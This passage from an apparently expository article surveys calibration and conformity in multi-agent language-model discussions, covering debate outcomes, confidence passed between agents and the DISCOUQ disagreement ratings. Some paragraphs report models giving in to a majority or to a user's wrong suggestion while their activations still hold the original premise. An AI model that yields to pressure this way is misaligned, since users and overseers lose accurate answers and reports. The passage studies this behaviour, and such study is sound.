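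The discussion did not improve the answers much either. The final answer was at most about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first vote. Stopping whenever the first three answers agreed kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full procedure and cut the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7. These models are not recent and ran without extended reasoning, so discussion may help stronger models more.

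Longer debates produce more agreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of the groups that began divided were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when the models reflected without debating. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer on 73% to 83% of the questions.

A model that adopts the majority's answer may not have changed how it represents the facts internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the activations of models that had switched to the majority's answer and found that, in three of four models, the activations still contained the premise behind the original answer. Small changes to the set-up can also greatly affect how often a model gives in. When the researchers hid a small Qwen model's own earlier answer from it, the rate rose from 8% to 89%.

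A model with low entropy before a discussion can still change its answer during it. Guo and colleagues had a simulated user suggest a wrong option after GPT-5.4 answered. The model switched 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the subject, on questions where all 50 of its earlier samples had agreed, and 16% to 30% of the time on the other questions. Pressure from a user may affect a model differently from pressure from another model, but the result is another reason to record each model's answer distribution before any exchange.

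### Confidence inherited from other agents

When several models, or agents, each carry out part of a task, one agent's output often becomes another's input. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent that accepts a confident claim also takes on the uncertainty behind it, often without a record of where the claim came from. Suppose B reports 1942 to a third agent, which repeats it in every sample. Its entropy is zero, and 1942 now leads A's answer by two votes to one, but the third agent's vote adds no evidence.

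Shared memory can make this worse, because a later agent may retrieve an earlier agent's guess as a fact. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend storing the confidence with each entry. They also suggest handling conflicts between agents by weighting claims by reliability, sending disputes to an arbiter and keeping dissenting views on record. Some systems attach the sender's uncertainty to each message so that the receiver can give doubtful claims less weight. This does not help if the sender is confidently wrong, and Lin and colleagues caution that sharing confidence scores may encourage agents to conform.

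Comparing a discussion with a run of the same agents working alone can show how much of their agreement came from communication. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, trained a neural network on such pairs of runs to estimate whether the group's answer was right. Across five benchmarks and five patterns of communication, including one with none, the network's AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.728 for the majority's share of the vote. Adding the run without communication raised the AUROC by only 0.006. Most of the gain came from other inputs, such as how often the agents had been right or wrong together on similar training questions.

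### The structure of a disagreement

Vote counts and divergences also ignore the reasons behind the answers. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, had five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answer independently, each with instructions for a different style of reasoning. When they disagreed, the same model read all five explanations and rated six features of the dispute:

- how much the majority's and minority's evidence overlapped
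- whether the minority introduced new information
- how strong the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority's language sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the explanations diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, used these ratings and the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority was right. Its AUROC averaged 0.802 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.770 for the vote share alone, and its calibration error was 3.6 points instead of 8.4. The method needed one extra call for each disputed question, and 59% of all questions were disputed. On an easy set of science questions with few errors, it did worse than the vote share, with an AUROC of 0.766 compared with 0.796.

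Jiang trained the regression on known answers but left the vote share uncorrected, so the improvement in calibration is weak evidence that the ratings are useful. When Huang and colleagues corrected the vote share in the same way, its calibration error was 7.0 points, compared with 7.1 for Jiang's method. The AUROCs were also close, at 0.726 and 0.735. The error of Jiang's method rose to 15.8 points on communication patterns absent from its training data.

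Jiang also replaced two of the five copies with a small Llama model. The group disagreed less often, but the vote share predicted errors better. Its AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.881 on TruthfulQA and from 0.647 to 0.675 on a set of yes-or-no questions. The ratings cannot help with unanimous errors. If all five explanations lead to the wrong answer, 1942, there is no minority argument to rate, and the method uses the same default values as it would if all five were right.
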